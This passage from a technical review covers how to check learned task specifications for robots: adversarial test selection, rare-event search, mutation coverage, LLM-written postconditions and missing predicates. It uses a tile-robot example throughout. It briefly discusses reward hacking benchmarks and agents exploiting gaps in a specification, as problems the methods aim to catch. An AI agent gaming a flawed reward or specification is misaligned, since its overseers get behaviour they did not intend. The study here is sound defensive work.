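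They then let an adversary choose the mazes, favouring those where the agent had the highest regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selected more of those mazes. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which edited mazes and was given the best possible score for each, worked in all three tasks even when such mazes made up only 0.001% of the original distribution.

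Without knowing the best possible score, the adversary had to estimate it from past attempts. In the keys-and-chests task, the editing method then did worse than random sampling, because the agent rarely scored well enough on the informative mazes to show what score was possible. An adversary that can only replay mazes from the generator also can't help if the generator never produces an informative one.

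In these experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents rather than checking specifications, and they assumed that a reliable reward for the true goal was available in every maze. Someone checking a learned specification has no such reward. A program could instead choose maps on which two candidate specifications lead to different behaviour, but it would miss any error both candidates share.

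### Searching for rare events

Other methods keep the environment fixed and steer the tests towards unlikely runs. In importance splitting, a program gives each state an importance value. A higher value suggests a higher chance of reaching the rare event from that state (*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2025). The program runs simulations until some reach a higher importance level, then starts new simulations from those points.

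Suppose a robot acting at random has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching water, and from there a 1 in 50 chance of going straight on to a charger. The sequence occurs on average once in 2,500 runs, so ordinary sampling needs about 7,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With splitting, the program can run 200 simulations from the start and another 200 from the points where the robot reached water. These 400 simulations find the sequence about 96% of the time.

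The saving depends on knowing that water is a step towards a counterexample. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the program sets the levels. If the engineer has two candidate specifications, progress through their product automaton could provide the levels. If nobody has thought of the drying rule, the program has no basis for treating water as important.

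For STL specifications, robustness can provide the levels. In *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) set a series of robustness thresholds so that about half of the samples at each level reach the next, then multiply the proportions. Ten levels are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

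The estimates can be too low, making a system look safer than it is. In a simulation of a small plane landing on a wire with a noisy control surface, the method estimated a 0.026% probability of failure from 18,189 simulations. Ordinary sampling with 50,000 simulations gave 0.13%, five times as high. Scher and colleagues warn that the method may not work for chaotic systems or for specifications about abrupt, sparse events, because robustness is then a poor indicator that a violation is close.

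Another approach is to prove as much as possible and test only what remains. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary software. Its tool, DiSE, splits the possible inputs into regions, uses a solver to settle the regions it can, and samples inside the others. In one test, DiSE needed about 520 program runs to decide whether a failure rate met a required limit. Plain sampling could not decide the cases closest to the limit within 200,000 runs. When the failure rate was above about 1%, plain sampling took less computation.

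The same idea could save a person many questions. Suppose 2% of random runs touch water ("wet" runs), and the person has already confirmed exactly what counts as success in a dry run. A program can then prove that the learned specification is right about every dry run, so only wet runs need testing. If the specification agrees with the person on 60 wet runs, this bounds its error rate on wet runs at 5% and its overall error rate at 2% × 5% = 0.1%. Without the proof, the same overall bound would take 3,000 tests.

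This bound depends on the 2% figure. If the robot moves to a wetter building where half the runs touch water, the same 60 tests can only bound the overall error at 2.5%, even if wet runs look the same in both buildings. Ray and Thakkar likewise assume the engineer knows how often each input occurs, and they leave uncertain distributions for future work.

### Testing what the agent will do

The main concern is what an optimising agent will do, so the engineer can train one on the learned specification and show the person how it behaves. In the puddle example, a single run would reveal the missing rule.

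Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build this into a method for repairing rewards. The method trains a policy on the current reward, then asks a person to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple controller already in use. It learns a correction to the reward from the answers, then repeats the process. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the person disliked, and leaves the reward unchanged where it already ranked the trajectories correctly. On a set of benchmarks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from a simulated person who knew the true reward and sometimes made mistakes.

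Methods that learn reward machines get tests of this kind during training. Parac and colleagues' method learns a new machine whenever the current one does not seem to fit a trace the agent produces. Noisy rewards can cause a mismatch by chance, so a baseline algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replays the trajectory until it has enough samples to estimate the average reward. These methods get their verdicts from the environment, but for a learned task specification, the person has to supply them.

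Tests from a trained agent cover few of the possible behaviors. If the agent and the map are both deterministic, a hundred runs from the same starting point are identical. A repaired specification can also lead the agent to a new fault, so the engineer has to retrain and retest the agent after each repair. An agent trained for longer, or one scored on energy instead of steps, may find a fault that the first agent had no incentive to exploit.

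The engineer can combine agent runs with random ones by tossing a coin before each test to decide which kind to use. If 300 such tests all agree, the error on the mixture is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Each kind makes up half of the mixture, so the error on either kind is at most 2%. The bound for agent runs holds only for the agent and maps used in the tests.

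## What incomplete properties and missing predicates leave unchecked

A model checker looks only for violations of the properties that somebody has written down. If specification S passes all of them, then

L(S) ⊆ L(P₁) ∩ L(P₂) ∩ … ∩ L(Pₙ).

A learned specification that passes every check accepts only traces that satisfy all the properties, but the intended task may allow far fewer traces than the properties do. If the specification accepts an unwanted trace that satisfies every property, even an exhaustive search for violations will not find it.

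Suppose an engineer states "never touch lava" and "eventually reach a charger" but forgets the drying rule. Candidate A accepts exactly the traces that satisfy both stated properties, so it is the most permissive specification that passes.

| Steps | Traces A accepts | Of these, break the drying rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| 4 | 65 | 26 | 40% |
| 10 | 58,025 | 41,338 | 71% |

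A accepts 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ traces of n steps, because each step has three possible tiles other than lava, and the 2ⁿ traces with only water and dryers never reach a charger. The share of accepted traces that break the rule approaches 100% as traces get longer, since each extra step gives a wet robot another chance to charge. These counts weight all traces equally, so they don't predict how often a particular robot would break the rule.

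Missing requirements may matter more than programming mistakes. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

### Measuring gaps by mutation

Hardware engineers have a similar problem when a chip design passes every property, because the list may be too short. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi's *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* describes a way to look for gaps. A program makes a small change to the design, such as flipping one signal in one state, and runs the model checker again. If every property still holds, the properties do not cover the changed part, so either a property is missing or that part is redundant.

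Coverage checks differ from vacuity checks in that they change the system instead of the property. Chockler and colleagues add that these changes should affect only what the system controls. Changing whether a tile contains water would make no sense for the tile robot, which has to cope with whatever floor it is given.

The same method works on a learned automaton. The DFA for the intended task has five states and four letters, so it has 20 transitions. Redirecting one transition to any of the four other states gives 80 altered automata, or mutants. Candidate A has three states and 12 transitions, which gives 24 mutants. Checking them all against the lava and charger properties gives these results:

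| Mutant | From the intended task | From candidate A |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a new trace and fails a property | 40 | 14 |
| Accepts a new trace and passes both properties | 14 | 0 |
| Accepts no new trace | 26 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 24 |

The two properties miss the 14 mutants in the second row. One of these mutants accepts "wc", which neither property rules out. Adding the drying rule catches all 14. The mutants in the third row are only stricter than the original, so no inclusion check can catch them.

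But the engineer needed the correct automaton to produce those 14 mutants, and that automaton is what they were trying to find. If the method starts from candidate A instead, it finds no gap. A already accepts every trace that the two properties allow, so any mutant that accepts a new trace must violate one of them. The properties therefore catch every permissive mutant, even though the drying rule is still missing.

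The engineer can also use A's mutants to test A against a person's judgement instead of against the properties. Each of the ten stricter mutants rejects some trace that A accepts. The shortest such traces are "c", "dc", "cc", "cd", "cw" and "wc", and the engineer can ask the person whether each should be accepted. If the person has already demonstrated "c" and "dc", four questions remain, and the answer to "wc" shows that A is wrong.

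### How complete machine-written specifications are

Language models now write many specifications for ordinary software, and researchers have used mutation to measure how much these specifications leave out. Most of this work concerns postconditions, which state what must be true when code finishes. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example for a function that swaps upper and lower case. A verifier accepts the machine-written specification, even though it allows any result for a capital letter and excludes valid inputs such as "+".

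In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) had five models write postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from real projects. They called a set of postconditions complete if the correct code satisfied it and every faulty version of the code violated it. GPT-5 wrote complete sets most often, but for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. For most models, fewer than half of the sets that the correct code satisfied were complete.

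In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models scored between 1.2% and 28.1% on 164 small problems. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepted every correct input-output pair, an average of 756 per problem, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect pairs. Even for reference specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed the proofs of acceptance only 30.5% of the time. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications. The newest models in both studies date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

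People overlook gaps in specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated check exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

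In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) found a similar weakness by mutating the code instead. Their tool makes small changes to programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and reports any change that the specification fails to catch. They ran it on 794 programs and inspected 284 uncaught changes by hand, which revealed five weak specifications.

The yield is low partly because some mutants behave exactly like the original program. With learned automata, a tool can filter these out automatically by searching the product of each mutant and its original for a trace that distinguishes them, and removing the mutant if none exists. None of the 104 mutants in the tile example is equivalent to its original.

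### What the measurements compare with

All these measurements need a reference that is treated as correct. Zhang and Zhai start from working code and its tests, and call their measure a proxy for completeness. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) judge machine-written hardware properties against 83 verified designs, each with 20 versions that contain a single bug. They point out that engineers usually write properties before they know whether the design is correct, so they don't have a verified design to use.

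*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that properties generated from an unverified implementation may reproduce its errors. It also notes that a mutation score depends on which faults someone chose to inject, and that a high score does not show that a property matches the original requirements.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one language model turned numeric eligibility criteria for clinical trials into a formal specification, and another wrote code to satisfy it. When both received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, the code passed verification at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the check caught every mutant. A mistake in the list would have affected both the specification and the code, so it would not have shown up in these scores.

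Maji then had each model read the original text separately. With the same model in both roles, the code matched the specification for 54 of 91 documents (59%). In 24 of the others, the two readings directly contradicted each other. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because Maji requested a literal reading in one and an interpretation of the clinical intent in the other. All 54 specifications that matched the code passed every mutation test, but matching readings can both be wrong.

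*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents an analysis that needs no reference design. It looks for "forgotten cases", where the properties do not constrain some output at some point in time. An engineer inspects each case and either adds a property or marks the output as intentionally unconstrained.

For a learned task, the output is the verdict on a trace. The lava and charger properties can only rule traces out, so on their own they leave the verdict open for every trace that A accepts. Adding a sufficient condition for success settles some of these verdicts. If the engineer states that reaching a charger without touching lava or water is always acceptable, only "cw" and "wc" remain undecided among the five two-step traces. Seeing "wc" could remind the engineer of the drying rule.

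The number of undecided traces rises to 12 at three steps and 50 at four, so the engineer would have to start with the shortest. The analysis also finds only traces that the properties leave undecided. If someone had wrongly stated that reaching a charger without touching lava is always sufficient, the analysis would count "wc" as decided.

### Incomplete properties and wrong properties

A list of correct properties never rules out an acceptable trace, even if the list is incomplete. A wrong property rules out at least one, and the consequences depend on how the learner uses the property. Roy and Huang's simulations of the LTLf learner described earlier included hints from the teacher. They define a hint h as correct if L(T) ⊆ L(h), where T is the target. A stated property must meet the same condition to be correct.

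The teacher gave hints at two levels. At the first, it identified only the type of requirement, for instance by answering "yes" when asked whether events were happening in the wrong order. At the second, it gave a specific requirement as a formula, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery". The learner then did one of two things:

- **Ranking:** it compared formulas that resembled the hint first but kept all the others.
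- **Pruning:** it searched only formulas that fitted the hint, and widened the search only if none of them agreed with the person's labels.

The table shows how often the learner found the target and how many questions it asked on average when it compared every remaining rival:

| Hint | Free traces: found | Questions | Environments: found | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
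| Correct first-level, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct first-level, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong first-level, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong first-level, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
| Wrong second-level, pruning | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | not reported | not reported |

Pruning with correct first-level hints saved 10% of the questions on free traces and 16% in environments. Correct second-level hints saved about two questions per run on targets that had such a hint. When the learner used hints only for ranking, wrong hints did no harm, but correct hints saved almost no questions. The learner also asked few questions when it pruned with wrong first-level hints, but this was because many of those runs stopped early with the wrong formula.

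Suppose the person in the tile task gives the wrong hint "never touch water", accepts "c" and "dc", and rejects "lc" and "wc". The formula "reach a charger and touch neither lava nor water" fits the hint and all four labels, so the learner does not widen its search. Every formula still under consideration rejects "wdc", so the learner never queries it. If the person had already demonstrated "wdc", none of these formulas would fit, and the learner would widen its search.

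Roy and Huang chose incorrect second-level hints that excluded as few short acceptable traces as possible. Such hints rarely conflict with a label, so cruder mistakes, which would conflict more often, might do less damage. If one hint in ten were wrong in this way, pruning would save about two questions per task but return a wrong formula about 4% of the time. The savings don't justify that error rate unless questions take a great deal of time or effort to answer.

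Common mistakes in writing LTL can make a property too weak or too strong. The drying rule is too weak if "always" is dropped, and too strong if "until" is written instead of "weak until". A learner that pruned with the overly strong rule could discard the intended task.

Before relying on a property, the engineer can show the person a trajectory that the property forbids but that otherwise looks successful. For "never touch water", that could be "cw". If the person accepts it, the property is wrong. A rejection is weaker evidence, since the person might have rejected the trajectory for another reason. The person can also correct a mistake during ordinary model checking, because they see each counterexample and can overrule the property. They can't do this if a program uses the property to label traces automatically.

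### Missing predicates

Now suppose the robot has no water sensor, so crossing water adds nothing to its trace. "Drive through water, then charge" and "go straight to the charger" produce the same trace, "c". Any automaton or formula must accept both trajectories or reject both, although the person accepts only one. Nobody can state the drying rule as a property either, because it needs the missing water predicate.

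The robot can take 25 trajectories of up to three steps that reach a charger and avoid lava. Seven break the drying rule, and candidate A wrongly accepts all seven. Without a water sensor, the 25 trajectories produce these traces:

| Recorded trace | Acceptable trajectories | Unacceptable trajectories | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cc | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cd | 3 | 1 | 1 |
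| dc | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any three-step trace | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate A gets seven of the 25 wrong, and no possible specification gets fewer wrong, so more demonstrations, questions or computing time would not help.

In CEDAR, the Minecraft system from earlier sections, a language model chooses the predicates for each task from a fixed inventory. Chen and colleagues note that the model cannot create new sensors. The inventory has 1,404 symbols for objects but only nine for events and conditions such as night. Quantities also need predicates, so if a task requires three blocks of cobblestone and there is no predicate for "has three", the automaton may accept a run that collects too few.

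The language model can also fail to select a predicate that is in the inventory. If the robot then fails in a way the simulator detects, CEDAR can add symbols and restart learning. Otherwise, the automaton can reach an accepting state without capturing the whole instruction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

The reported average overlap coefficient between the selected symbols and those in 44 validated skill automata is 0.92. The standard overlap coefficient divides the number of shared symbols by the size of the smaller set. If a task needs lava, charger, water and dryer and the model selects all but water, the coefficient is still 3/3, or 1, so a high average does not rule out omissions. The comparison also left out constraints, in which omissions are harder for the simulator to detect.

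Using several language models does not solve this problem if they share a vocabulary. In NeuroSTAR, which compares translations of written requirements, Saha and colleagues give every generator the same library of predicates and check that each formula uses only those. If the library has no predicate for water, every generator must leave out the drying rule, and their formulas may still agree perfectly. Maji's system also has a fixed vocabulary, but it records any other terms a model tries to use. An engineer could do the same for robot tasks and treat each unavailable predicate on record as a possible gap.

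Conflicting labels can also reveal a missing predicate. If a person accepts one trajectory with the trace "c" and rejects another with the same trace, the two may differ in something that no predicate captures. The engineer has to show more than one trajectory per trace to find such conflicts. CEDAR's learner reuses its stored answers, so it would not look for them.

### Missing reward features

A reward function can have the same problem. In Zhou and Li's method, the reward is a weighted sum of features, ω · f(s). If the only features are "at a charger" and "on lava", then "dc" and "wc" have identical feature totals, so they earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

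This undermines the guarantee that comes from matching the demonstrator's features. Suppose the true reward also includes a feature g for charging while wet, with weight −v. If a policy's listed feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its expected reward can still fall short by up to

ε + v · |g(policy) − g(expert)|,

where g(policy) and g(expert) are the discounted totals of the missing feature. If the expert always takes "dc", the policy always takes "wc" and γ is 0.69, the listed features match exactly, so ε is 0. The missing feature differs by 0.69. With v = 10, the policy loses 6.9, which is everything that the charger was worth.

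A stated property can still catch this policy if the environment model records whether the robot is wet, because the model checker does not depend on the reward's features. But the learner cannot use the counterexample to correct the reward. Zhou and Li's objective tries to score safe policies above counterexamples, and the margin between the two policies here is

ω · (μ_dc − μ_wc) = 0

for every choice of weights. The engineer has to add a feature, and it must depend on the robot's history.

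### What partial properties still achieve

An incomplete list of properties can still remove most errors. Candidate B, "reach a charger", accepts 37 of the 64 possible three-step traces, and 24 of those 37 are unacceptable. Adding "never touch lava" eliminates 18 of the 24 without excluding any acceptable trace. At four steps, it eliminates 110 of the 136 unacceptable traces that B accepts.

Some evidence suggests that partial specifications catch real errors in software. Lahiri reports that machine-written postconditions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds from large Java projects. The bugs they caught included some that an established tool for inferring program properties had missed.

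The remaining errors may be harder to find than those the properties removed. Chockler and colleagues point out that the designer often writes the specification too, so behaviour missing from the specification has probably also escaped the designer's attention. An engineer who never thought about water would leave it out of the properties, the test maps and perhaps the sensors, and adding more properties about lava would not help.

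### Can trajectories prompt new properties?

Showing people complete trajectories might help them notice what they forgot. Someone who watches the robot go through a puddle and then plug itself in might object, whereas reading the trace "c" gives them no reason to think about water. They could then state the drying rule, which would apply to every trace, instead of correcting a single label.

No study discussed here tests this directly. Roy and Huang allowed hints in response to trajectories, but their teacher was a program that already knew the target. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, drawing trajectories did not significantly improve people's judgements of specifications. The experiment used winning the game as a fixed stand-in for the person's intentions, so participants had no new requirement to discover.

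Lahiri describes more encouraging results for TiCoder, a tool that shows programmers examples on which candidate programs behave differently. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of machine-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. But the developers accepted or rejected individual examples and did not have to turn their objections into general rules.

Writing a correct rule from an example can be much harder. In Danas and colleagues' study, most of the students who kept using the special counterexamples still failed to write a correct rule. In Wilde and colleagues' study, the people who relaxed their traffic rules had already written them, and the screen listed each violation. Amaral and colleagues did find missing requirements by inspecting surviving mutants, but they were experts examining their own tool's output.

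People could probably contribute without writing the rule themselves. The engineer could ask what was wrong with a rejected trajectory, translate the answer into a property, and test the property on a few new trajectories. If the answer was "the robot was wet", one test would be "wdc", where the robot gets wet but dries off before charging.

If the new property needs a new predicate, the old labels may no longer be usable. An accepted trace "c" could have come from a dry robot or one that drove through water after charging, and the learner needs data that distinguishes the two. The engineer should keep the original recordings as well as the traces, so that a program can add the missing observation to trajectories the person has already judged.
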